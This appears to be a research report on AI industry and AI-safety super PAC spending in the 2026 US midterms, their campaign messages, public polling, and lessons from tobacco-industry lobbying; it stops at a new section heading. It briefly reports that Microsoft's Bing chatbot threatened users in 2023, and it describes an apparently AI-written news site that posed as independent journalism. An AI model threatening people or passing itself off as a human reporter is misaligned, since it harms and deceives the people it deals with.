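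The defeat was embarrassing for Leading the Future, but it is weak evidence that AI money doesn't work, because Republicans did badly across the country and Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Big spenders with no particular interest in AI laws also lost. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

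Kansas offers a rough comparison. Alliance for a Better Future spent $81,000 there on the Republican senator Roger Marshall, who also lost. Graham lost despite receiving more than 50 times as much AI money. The results can't show whether she would have lost by more without it, or whether being known as the industry's candidate lost her votes.

The $600,000 that Public First spent against Evans, a sitting Republican in Colorado, may have contributed very little to Rutinel's victory, because many sitting Republicans lost that year. Public First also supported Republicans, and its candidate in Alabama lost even though the state had redrawn the district to favor his party. Voters didn't consistently reward politicians who had opposed the industry, either. Maine replaced Collins with a Democrat, although she had co-sponsored the 2025 amendment that removed the moratorium on state AI laws.

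Anger over data centers is the other main explanation for the industry's losses. Residents in many areas object to the centers' demands on electricity, water and land. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits this anger with helping Democrats in key races. Its effect is hard to separate from the wider swing to the Democrats. Newsweek scored members of Congress on data centers from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), and Rouhandeh reports that Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Voters who disliked data centers would therefore often have chosen the same candidate as voters who disliked President Trump.

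Ballot measures are better evidence because they carry no party label. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 such measures, which strongly suggests that the anger wasn't just a side effect of the Democratic victory. But a vote against a data center doesn't show whether the voter wants developers to publish safety plans or hire auditors. Politicians may still treat data centers and AI safety as one issue, in which case anger about electricity bills could help pass a frontier safety law that few voters have heard of.

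### Did any legislator change course because of the money?

No legislator is publicly known to have changed a vote or dropped an AI bill because of a super PAC. The closest thing to direct evidence is one person's guess that Leading the Future had frightened Governor Hochul before she rewrote the RAISE Act.

The most visible legislators did not become more cautious about frontier AI bills after the campaign against Bores, though fear may have kept others from introducing bills. Illinois enacted a law with mandatory audits in July 2026, weeks after Bores lost, even though Leading the Future had spent money on congressional primaries there. Also in July, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced a federal bill that would let the government halt a dangerous model. California enacted its two laws on AI auditors in September.

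In at least one case, Leading the Future supported a politician despite his position on AI safety, spending $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin treat this as a sign that the group had strayed far from its original mission. The group may also have hoped to win Moran over, but no public evidence shows that he has changed his mind.

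The evidence of a backlash is better. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House helped defeat, campaigned against AI super PACs and won his state senate race in June. He said afterward that he would keep working on AI policy there. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organizers attributed to anger at spending against candidates who favor AI regulation. That explanation is self-serving, but the timing fits, since Bores lost during those ten days. There is stronger evidence that the backlash contributed to Brockman's decision to stop giving, because his message to staff mentioned the effect on OpenAI. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

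Leading the Future has also softened its public position. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto said after the New York primary that it would keep supporting candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". He also told CNBC that the group supports the RAISE Act, although it had just spent $8 million attacking Bores, the act's sponsor. The group supports the weaker version that Hochul signed and had opposed Bores for promoting the stronger one. It seems to have accepted that voters want some regulation, without giving up much on what the rules should require.

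The money spent on sure winners could still matter because it may buy access to them. Industry-friendly AI groups had spent $11 million on Democrats by late October, according to Rouhandeh, and Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. Only one of those Democrats, Ritchie Torres of New York, received more than $1 million. In a 2016 experiment, Kalla and Broockman found that ordinary campaign donors get better access to congressional offices, and members who won with a super PAC's support have at least as much reason to give it access. Any effect may appear in which AI bills those members sponsor or hold up in committee in 2027.

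## What do the campaigns tell voters and lawmakers, and does it persuade them?

Opponents of AI safety bills argue that states should not write the rules for AI, and that state rules will eliminate American jobs and help China. They rarely argue that AI needs no rules. Supporters talk about children, catastrophes and billionaires. Both sides' election advertisements usually don't mention AI. Polls show that most Americans favor safety rules, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether either side's messages changed anyone's mind about an AI safety bill.

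### The case against state rules

In November 2025, President Trump called for a single federal AI standard and complained of a "patchwork" of state rules, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports. An early advertisement against Alex Bores made the same argument, warning that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

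The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, which promoted Ted Cruz's revised moratorium in June 2025, also warned of a patchwork of state laws. It added that a single state should not set AI rules for the whole country, which is a different problem. Developers face many sets of rules if every state goes its own way, but only one, which may be too strict, if they follow California's law everywhere. One law can hardly cause both problems, but overriding state laws would solve either, which may be why campaigners seldom separate them.

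The patchwork argument can appeal even to people who want AI regulated. In *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026), a spokesperson for Leading the Future says the group wants a national framework that offers protections while fostering innovation. A voter who finds this appealing may not ask whether the national rules would be as strong as the state rules they replaced.

The argument about China is more alarming. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta has funded, ran a television advertisement that said "America can't lose this race to China" (Axios, 2025). A year earlier it had run more than 150 Facebook advertisements against AI regulation, including one that called such regulation "pro-China legislation".

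Those Facebook advertisements also said that AI regulation would hurt small businesses. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* points out that the ads did not specify which legislation, so the claim is hard to check. It is mostly wrong about frontier safety laws, whose main duties fall only on large developers. It was more reasonable about Colorado's 2024 act, which also put duties on companies that merely used AI to make decisions about people.

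Opponents also attack the people behind the bills. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reports that two nonprofits with staffing and financial ties to the Left, Encode and the Secure AI Project, ran coordinated campaigns for AI bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Those ties may well matter to readers, but outside help does not explain why Republican legislators agreed with the bills. More than 50 Republican legislators protested when the White House attacked Utah's bill. Supporters also have donors with a stake in the legislation, most obviously Anthropic.

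### Would safety rules help China win?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article by Abiri (2025), argues that giving up safety rules to stay ahead of China is a bad trade. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in the thirteen months to early 2025. If rivals catch up within months, the article argues, a country that drops its safeguards gets only a brief lead.

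A small gap can also support the opposite conclusion, because a country that is only slightly ahead can lose its lead through a short delay. The argument about China therefore depends on how much delay a particular law would cause. California's SB 53 lets a developer release a model without any official's approval, so it is hard to see how it would delay a large company by even a month. The FRONTIER Act would let officials halt a model, which could cause a much longer delay, so the argument is stronger against that law.

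Abiri also claims that good regulation often speeds up innovation. The evidence for this is weaker, because much of the research concerns environmental rules. One review Abiri cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is a reason to doubt predictions of disaster, but it does not show that AI rules would help.

Leading the Future has gone further and accused its opponents of helping China. Its spokesperson referred to "groups who want to open the door for China to dominate artificial intelligence", according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. This is a poor description of Public First. Two of the Texas candidates it supported, Democrat Colin Allred and Republican Carlos De La Cruz, wanted to use export controls on advanced chips to slow China down. NOTUS counts the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced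 chips to China as a win for the industry. Those sales help Chinese developers more directly than asking American companies to publish safety plans does.

### What supporters say

Child safety is the supporters' most widely shared message. It helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, and Doug Fiefia built Utah's HB 286 partly around a teenager's suicide. But it fits some bills much better than others. Fiefia's bill would have required developers to publish child-protection plans. More than 150 parents asked Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act unchanged, but that act has no such requirement. It deals with incidents that kill or injure large numbers of people or cause enormous damage, so it would not cover a chatbot that encouraged one child to commit suicide. Parents may support the RAISE Act for other reasons, but anyone who presents it as a law to protect children from chatbots is misleading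 them.

Warnings of catastrophe are closer to what the frontier laws address, but they are harder to test. Abiri writes that deregulation "puts bioweapon capabilities in everyone's hands" in the medium term. This forecast is exaggerated, because a person with good instructions would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. A more careful claim would be that advanced models could help more people attempt a bioweapon attack, and that developers should test for this before release.

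The third message, which Bores relied on heavily, is that billionaires are buying elections to avoid regulation. On the night he lost his primary, he said that "oligarchs" had spent over $10 million to make an example of him. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million, so his figure was at least a quarter too high, and AI groups spent more to help him than to stop him. He was right that several of the network's main donors also support President Trump.

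### Build American AI and the other messengers

Some groups run ads about AI policy that don't ask people to vote for a candidate. The largest such group connected to Leading the Future is its advocacy arm, Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group would promote federal regulation in place of state rules and appeared ready to target politicians who wanted their states to regulate AI. Gizmodo reports that the group began with a $10 million campaign on television, websites and social media.

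By August 2026, Build American AI was also running ads supporting data centers in battleground states, according to *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (Curi, 2026). Public anger about data centers was becoming a major issue in the midterms, and arguments about state and federal powers did little to answer complaints about electricity bills.

Other groups have announced campaigns of very different sizes. A former Trump aide started the Innovation Council's $100 million ad campaign to promote the president's AI agenda (MediaPost, *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*). Building America's Future, also pro-Trump, says that separate state rules would let Democrats shape AI policy and cede innovation to China, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. On the other side, Public First Action has launched a $15 million project to win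 conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

| Group | Campaign | Announced or reported budget |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation Council | Promotes Trump's AI agenda during the 2026 midterms | $100 million |
| Build American AI | Calls for one national approach to AI | $10 million |
| American Edge Project | 2025 television advertisement about China | Seven figures |
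| Building America's Future | National television advertisement for a federal standard, shown online in Washington | Six figures |
| Public First Action | Seeks conservative support for AI safeguards | $15 million |

Most of these figures are what the groups, or people close to them, said the groups would spend. The groups may spend less than that, and announcing a large number is itself a way to impress politicians.

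Several campaigns target lawmakers more than the public. Building America's Future limited its online advertisements to Washington, and the American Edge Project has sponsored newsletters that people in Congress read. The American Edge Project's 2024 Facebook advertisements asked people to write to their representatives and gave them a template letter about China's lead in AI patent filings. The group spent between $150,000 and $190,000 to reach between 6 million and 7.5 million people, or about 2.5 cents each.

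A legislator who receives a hundred of these letters can't tell how many of the people who clicked would have written without the advertisement. The same problem affects Build American AI's claim to have nearly a million "grassroots" supporters. Johnston writes in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that the group built that list through extensive paid advertising. The people on it may sincerely agree with the group, but the size of the list partly reflects how much the group spent on advertising.

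Safety groups use many of the same methods. The Utah billboards about David Sacks and the Massachusetts advertisements about Representative Lori Trahan each targeted an official who could affect a bill.

### An AI-written news site

In 2026, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received an interview request about a Tennessee AI bill from Michael Chen, supposedly a reporter for the Wire by Acutus, a news site with no named editors. Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of OpenAI, could not find any such person. An AI detector classified 69% of the site's 94 articles as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. The site's public code also contained a field for suggesting questions to an "AI interviewer".

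This is good evidence that software wrote most of the site, despite its claim to offer independent reporting. The evidence about who paid for it is much weaker. The president of Novus, a public relations firm, shared the site's articles. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. Johnston infers that Leading the Future may be using the site. But consulting firms have many clients, and only about 15% of the articles concerned AI. Leading the Future and OpenAI both distanced themselves from the site, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

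The site probably persuaded very few people. Johnston found only four posts on Twitter that linked to it. A more realistic danger is that a busy legislative aide finds one of its articles while researching a bill and mistakes it for independent journalism.

### What the election advertisements leave out

Most of the AI super PACs' election advertisements do not discuss AI. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that opposes the industry, had collected more than 175 of them by August 2026, and its researchers told Jenkins that most did not raise AI as an issue. The group notes in its online library, *AI Super PACs* (2026), that it cannot catch every digital advertisement, so the collection is not a random sample. But Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) found the same pattern in more than 300 online video campaigns from both networks.

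Leading the Future's network praised the Democrat Ben McAdams in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, it called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement for Gober mentioned technology investment to "defeat China" but did not mention AI by name, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Public First's super PACs also ran advertisements that supported or criticized Trump depending on the audience.

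The first advertisement against Bores was unusual because it directly attacked his AI law, the RAISE Act. According to KION, Leading the Future released it alongside its first advertisement for Gober and gave both to CNN first. Attacking the law may not have been the best way to win votes in Manhattan, but it showed other legislators why the group was targeting Bores. Later advertisements attacked his past work at Palantir, a data company that has supplied the immigration agency ICE. That was a more promising subject in a Democratic primary, but a strange criticism for the network to make, because its donors include Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders.

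Super PACs have reason to avoid the subject of AI because, if voters distrust it, an advertisement saying that a candidate will protect AI companies from state laws could lose votes. An advertisement about immigration or Trump can help elect the same person, who may then vote the way the donors want. Public First has less reason to hide its aims, since most voters say they want safety rules, but it apparently also thinks that other subjects win more votes.

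Voters could learn very little about AI policy from the advertisements, or even from knowing who paid for them. Public First's Republican arm supported Alex Mealer, a Texas candidate who told the Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and would help turn Trump's AI framework into law. That framework would override many state laws, so on this question she sounded closer to Leading the Future than to the group that supported her.

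In Florida, both networks supported Byron Donalds for governor. Leading the Future, whose main goal is to override state AI laws, pledged $5 million to help him. Public First ran advertisements that cited his apparent opposition to overriding those laws. At least one network must have misjudged his position or cared more about gaining his goodwill than about whether he agreed with it.

### What do Americans want?

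Public First's co-founder Brad Carson told NOTUS that his side had $50 million and 85% of public opinion, while the other had $100 million and 15%. Polls support his general point about public opinion, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded, as the dispute over polling on SB 1047 showed.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 3,128 US adults, April and May 2025 | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed |
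| Pew Research Center, 5,023 US adults, June 2025 | Whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited | About half of each party said they were more concerned |
| Poll cited by Transformer, 2024 | Whether "taking a careful controlled approach" matters more than moving fast to be the first country with "extremely powerful AI" | Voters in both parties preferred the careful approach |

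The poll cited by Transformer comes closest to testing the message about China, because it offered voters the goal of winning a race. They still preferred caution, but few people would say they oppose being careful, and the words "extremely powerful AI" sound dangerous. More people might have chosen speed if the question had mentioned China.

None of these questions was about who should write the rules. Someone who wants AI regulated can consistently support either New York's right to pass its own law or a federal law that overrides it. Carson therefore cannot count everyone who wants safety rules as an opponent of pre-emption, and Leading the Future can win support for pre-emption even if it loses the argument about whether to regulate AI.

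### Do voters care enough to change their vote?

These polls also do not measure how much people care about the issue. A person can support AI safety rules and still vote entirely on the cost of living. Candidates' ads give some indirect evidence of what matters to voters, since candidates usually test messages before paying to broadcast them.

Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about "tech accountability" in 136 races for Congress or governor between July and October 2026. They came from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. According to the report, Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Even if the report missed some earlier advertisements, this is a large increase.

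However, very little of this advertising seems to have been about AI safety. The researchers' published list of search terms includes "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but not "artificial intelligence". The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. In Nebraska, an advertisement attacked Senator Pete Ricketts for supporting tax breaks for Meta, although Public First had spent money to help him in his primary.

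The issue was also a small part of the election. The Tech Oversight Project cites estimates of $60 million for these advertisements, about half of one percent of the more than $11 billion that Koltai estimates for the cycle's political advertising. The report emphasizes that the messages appeared in 86% of toss-up Senate races and every toss-up race for governor. But campaigns in close races buy more advertisements on almost every subject, and a race could count even if only one advertisement mentioned a data center. AI and technology had become useful topics for Democrats by 2026, but there is little sign that most voters ranked frontier safety among their top concerns.

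### Have the messages changed anyone's mind?

No public study appears to have tested the patchwork argument experimentally with the advertisements of 2025 and 2026, so there is no effect size for either side. Researchers could measure the effect by showing half of a random sample an advertisement about conflicting state rules, showing the other half something unrelated, and asking everyone whether Congress should override state AI laws. The campaigns have probably run similar tests privately, but they have little reason to publish the results.

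Changes in public opinion are weak evidence of whether the campaigns persuade people. The industry's allies advertised heavily in 2025 and 2026, and hostility to data centers grew anyway. The advertising may have failed, or hostility might have grown even faster without it. Earlier research on political advertising suggests modest effects at most, but it mainly measured votes for candidates. People may be easier to persuade about a subject they have thought about less.

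It is also hard to tell how much the messages persuaded lawmakers rather than giving them reasons for what they already wanted to do. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Texas Tribune that AI super PACs support candidates who already agree with them instead of trying to convert others. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center, which studies money in politics, expected a broader effect because policymakers would at least listen to a group that might spend against them.

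The patchwork argument has clearly spread beyond the industry's Republican allies, since the FRONTIER Act's sponsors include Democrats and use it too.

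## What did the tobacco industry achieve against legislation, and is AI similar?

Critics of the AI industry often compare its lobbying with the tobacco industry's. The comparison is useful because lawsuits in the 1990s forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, so researchers can check what executives said in public against what they wrote in private. But the documents are much better evidence of what the companies intended than of how far they changed the law.

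### Manufactured doubt

In December 1953, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The next month they ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, saying there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research. They funded research for decades, much of it on other possible causes of disease. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, wrote that "doubt is our product".

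Some of the early doubt about smoking's harms was reasonable, but it became much less so in 1964, when the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a cancer doctor who still told Congress in 1965 to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". That year Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packs and barred states from requiring any other.

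The companies also cast doubt on the harm of second-hand smoke. In 1982 the Surgeon General did not think the evidence proved that second-hand smoke caused disease, but advised nonsmokers to avoid it anyway. By 1986 there were 13 studies of second-hand smoke and lung cancer, and the National Cancer Institute's *Clean Indoor Air* (2020) says that any genuine controversy ended that year. Yet of the 106 review articles that Barnes and Bero examined in 1998, 39 concluded that second-hand smoke was harmless. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those 39. The companies may have paid scientists who already agreed with them, but they still made a settled question look open.

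Nobody has measured how long the tobacco industry's campaign delayed legislation. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over cigarettes until 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report on smoking. But tens of millions of voters smoked, tobacco-growing states had powerful members of Congress, and governments liked the tax revenue. These would have slowed regulation even if the companies had been honest about the science.

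### Are calls for more evidence about AI a delaying tactic?

Casper and colleagues argue that demands for "evidence-based" AI policy can serve the same purpose. They place a sentence from a 2024 letter against SB 1047 by Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress among old statements about tobacco and climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also criticize a 2024 article in which Bommasani and colleagues said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and a co-founder of World Labs, had ties to for-profit companies.

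Criticism of the undisclosed ties is fair, but the similar wording shows very little, because someone who honestly thinks the evidence is weak will use the same words as someone who is stalling. The doctor who testified in 1965 was wrong because strong evidence about smoking already existed. Frontier AI laws mostly concern disasters that have not happened, and experts disagree widely about how likely they are. Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues also quote, argue that there are no past data to check such estimates against. Asking for more evidence was therefore much more reasonable in the debate over SB 1047 than in the debate over cigarette warnings.

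A better argument in the paper is that waiting may not produce the evidence, because AI companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after nine successful missions. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend laws that make companies investigate and disclose risks, which governments can justify before anyone has proved how large the risks are.

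One way to judge whether a demand for evidence is sincere is to check whether the person making it supports rules that would produce that evidence. Governor Newsom and Fei-Fei Li, the World Labs co-founder, both do well on this test. Newsom signed SB 53, which requires incident reports, and Li helped lead the expert group that recommended them. A company that called the risks unproven while opposing every reporting duty would look much more like a tobacco company.

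AI companies sometimes play down the risks of their technology, but their executives have been far more open about danger than tobacco executives were. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Signing it did not commit their companies to supporting any particular law, though, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year.

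### Pre-empting local smoking laws

In the 1980s and 1990s, hundreds of cities and counties restricted smoking in restaurants and workplaces. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the industry's Tobacco Institute, said in 1995, "We could never win at the local level", according to Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, a campaign group. Companies could afford lobbyists in every state capital but not in every town, so the industry pressed states to forbid stricter local rules. The ban was often part of a state smoking law full of exemptions, which let legislators say they had restricted smoking.

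*Preemption in tobacco control* (Siegel et al., 1997) found that about 1,006 communities had passed tobacco ordinances by the end of 1995, and that the industry had advanced pre-emptive legislation in 29 states. In 1996, legislators introduced 26 bills containing pre-emption and enacted only two, but each of these laws could stop every town in a state from passing its own tobacco ordinances for years.

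CDC's *Preemptive State Tobacco Control Laws* (1999) reported that 18 states pre-empted local limits on smoking in workplaces or restaurants. The number was 19 at the end of 2004 and 12 at the end of 2009, according to CDC's *State Preemption of Local Smoke-Free Laws in Government Work Sites*. It was still 12 at the end of 2011. *Preemption in Tobacco Control* (Crosbie and Schmidt, 2020) found that states had fully repealed 10 of 25 such laws, after an average of 11 years. This average leaves out the 15 laws that states had not fully repealed, so it understates how long the laws tend to last.

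It is unclear whether these laws stopped towns from restricting smoking. Mowery, Babb and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions*, found that states with pre-emption in 2001 had an average of 35 local smoking ordinances, compared with 81 in states without it. The numbers varied so much from state to state that the difference could have been due to chance. States with pre-emption may also have already been less interested in restricting smoking.

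Following the same states over time gives a better comparison. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) covers 1999 to 2021. The table shows how many localities passed smoke-free workplace laws in the seven states that had pre-emption for only part of that period.

| State | Years with pre-emption | Localities passing laws during pre-emption | Localities passing laws after it ended |
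|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 1999–2005 | 2 | 27 |
| Louisiana | 1999–2006 | 0 | 21 |
| New Jersey | 1999–2006 | 3 | 1 |
| Iowa | 1999–2008 | 0 | 2 |
| Montana | 2005–2009 | 0 | 2 |
| Nevada | 1999–2006 | 0 | 0 |
| Rhode Island | 2005–2006 | 0 | 0 |

In total, 5 localities acted during pre-emption and 53 afterward. The later periods were about twice as long, so the yearly rate was roughly five times as high after pre-emption ended. Nearly all of the increase came from Illinois and Louisiana, and smoking bans were becoming more popular everywhere, so pre-emption did not cause the whole difference. But the pattern fits the lobbyists' stated goal.

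There is also some evidence that pre-emption harmed health. Oregon pre-empted new local laws but let towns keep the stricter ones they already had. A study that Mowery and colleagues describe found that nonsmoking bar and restaurant workers in the pre-empted towns had more of a tobacco-specific carcinogen in their bodies than those in towns that kept their laws.

Opponents of state AI laws have tried the same tactic at the federal level, most directly with the 2025 moratorium. They also make similar arguments. The tobacco industry told the public that businesses in different towns needed a "level playing field", while worrying in internal documents about falling cigarette sales. AI companies have a better case for uniform rules than the tobacco industry did, because their models are used across state lines, while smoke in a bar affects only the people there.

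AI companies have so far had much less success than the tobacco industry, since Congress has not overridden any state AI law. But a single federal statute overriding those laws would apply nationwide, and repealing it would usually take 60 votes in the Senate. If repeal took as long as it did for smoking laws, states would wait about 11 years.

Pre-emption can be written to expire. Rhode Island's pre-emption of local smoking laws ended in 2006 and Montana's in 2009, both on dates set in advance, so health groups did not have to win a repeal. The three-year limit in Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft would have worked the same way. New Jersey's and Louisiana's 2006 smoking laws instead explicitly allowed towns to pass stricter rules, and Trahan proposed the same approach for AI in November 2026.

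### Changing the subject from health to taxes

As tobacco companies lost the argument about health, they turned to other arguments. In 1984, when Minnesota was planning the first statewide paid advertising campaign against smoking, the Tobacco Institute proposed shifting the debate to "areas in which we have the most credible arguments", such as economics and government intervention. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions* (2020), the industry then recruited grocers and labor unions and more than tripled its annual lobbying spending in the state, from about $63,000 to about $230,000.

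Minnesota's governor ended the state's anti-smoking advertising campaign in 1993, citing a budget crisis, although the state expected a sizable reserve. While the anti-smoking program was running, cigarette consumption per person fell 26%, faster than in the country as a whole. Over the next four years it rose 3.1% in Minnesota while it fell nationally. This suggests ending the campaign affected smoking. It is less clear that lobbying caused the governor's decision, because health groups never challenged the claim of a budget crisis and did little to defend the program.

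The companies made the same kind of argument on a much larger scale in 1998, against a bill by Republican Senator John McCain. The bill grew out of a 1997 settlement between the companies and state attorneys general. The companies had agreed to pay and to limit their advertising, and in return they wanted protection from lawsuits, which only Congress could provide. McCain's committee approved a tougher version by 19 votes to 1. It would have replaced the companies' immunity with a cap of $8 billion a year on damages, given the FDA more control, and added $1.10 to the price of a pack, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill*. Time's *Up in Smoke* reports that the bill would have raised at least $516 billion over 25 years.

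The companies withdrew their support and ran advertisements attacking the bill as a huge tax increase. Most reports put the cost of the advertisements at $40 million, though the Monitor gives $50 million and McCain told the Senate he had heard $100 million (Congressional Record, 1998). Even $40 million was four times the cost of the "Harry and Louise" advertisements against President Clinton's health plan, but it was tiny compared with the bill's $516 billion cost. If the companies had expected to bear only 10% of that cost, with smokers paying the rest, reducing the bill's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points would have justified spending $40 million.

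On June 17, 1998, the Senate fell three votes short of the 60 needed to end debate on the tobacco bill, voting 57 to 42 (Voteview, *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 459*, 1998). A second vote sent the bill back to committee, where it died.

### Did the advertisements defeat the McCain bill?

The timing fits, and there is unusually good evidence of an offer to senators. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco-Free Kids Files FEC Complaint Against The Tobacco Industry* (1998) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Senator Mitch McConnell told Republicans on the day of the vote that the industry would run television advertisements supporting those who killed the bill. The Journal also reported that the industry's existing campaign had helped convince senators that public opinion could change. McCain blamed the advertisements. According to NBC News' *Will tobacco vote hurt Republicans?*, five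 Republicans who had supported the bill in committee voted to block it in June. A party spokesman said they had supported it in committee only to keep the process moving.

The bill may have had weak public support even without the companies' advertisements. California Healthline's *What The Public Wants From Anti-Smoking Legislation* reports that Blendon and Young, two Harvard researchers, found no survey in which support reached 60%. People disliked the size of the tax increase, worried about big government and doubted that the bill would reduce teenage smoking. The bill's supporters released a poll that found 62% in favor, so the results probably depended on the wording. The advertisements may still have reduced support, because the companies' main objections were also the tax increase and big government.

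From 1987 to early 1998, senators who voted against the bill received an average of $34,083 from the tobacco industry, while those who voted for it received $8,108, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, so the gap is weak evidence that the money changed votes. But the bill failed by only three votes, and the advertisements and the promise of more could easily have swayed that many senators.

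Five months after McCain's bill failed, the companies still agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and accepted some limits on advertising. Four other states had settled earlier for about $40 billion, which brought the total to a little under half of what the bill would have raised. The FDA gained no power over cigarettes.

Like the tobacco industry, AI super PACs avoid the subject that interests their donors and offer politicians help in elections. But nobody has reported AI donors promising advertisements to legislators just before a vote on a particular bill. The closer parallel may be the tobacco companies' change of position. They accepted regulation while it came with legal protection and fought it once Congress removed most of that protection. Some AI developers could similarly turn against federal safety rules if Congress offered them without overriding state law.

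### Why did Philip Morris support regulation in 2009?

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, broke with its rivals around 2000 by supporting FDA regulation. It backed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which Congress passed in 2009. Its rivals Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the act, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's best-selling brand.

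The nickname reflected a real advantage for Philip Morris, which sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States. Smaller brands would find it harder to win customers if the law restricted advertising. New products generally needed the FDA's permission, while those already on sale by early 2007 could stay on the market. The act also prohibited the FDA from banning cigarettes or requiring the removal of all their nicotine. McDaniel and Malone concluded in 2005 from Philip Morris's internal documents that the company supported regulation partly to repair its public image.

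However, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids also supported the act, which let the FDA regulate what goes into cigarettes and how companies sell them. According to the CDC, the act also partly repealed an older federal ban on state and local limits on cigarette advertising, so Philip Morris accepted less federal pre-emption of state and local rules than it had before. The company was already dominant in 2009, so it is hard to tell how much the act contributed to its later success. The act probably gave the company some protection from competitors, but it also gave the government powers that the industry had resisted for decades.

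Critics make a similar complaint about Anthropic's support for safety rules. But a law can help its corporate supporter and still protect the public, as with Philip Morris. The five main tobacco companies campaigned together against McCain's bill, and Congress passed a broad tobacco law only after the largest of them had changed sides. AI companies divided much earlier, when Anthropic offered conditional support for SB 1047. The tobacco example suggests that such divisions help a bill to pass, although Democrats also controlled Congress and the White House when the tobacco law passed in 2009.

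### Benefits and hidden documents

Cigarettes kill up to half of their long-term users and have few benefits. AI already helps people write software, study diseases and prove theorems, so a law that delays a useful model can do harm. The economic case against strict AI laws is therefore stronger than the tobacco industry's was, though it is much weaker against a requirement to publish a safety plan.

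Lawsuits have made some AI companies' emails public, but the industry has no archive like tobacco's that would show what executives privately believed about their products' risks or why they opposed a bill. This difference is the hardest to assess. The lack of an archive does not show that AI executives are sincere, since the tobacco executives met in New York in 1953 and most of their companies' papers did not become public until the 1990s.

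## What did chemical and fossil-fuel companies achieve against legislation, and is AI similar?

The chemical and fossil-fuel industries also fought safety and environmental laws for decades, sometimes with help from people who had worked for tobacco companies. Two of their campaigns left kinds of evidence that do not yet exist for AI lobbying. The former head of a chemical-industry front group has described how he ran it, and two economists have estimated how much lobbying reduced a climate bill's chance of passing.

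### Citizens for Fire Safety

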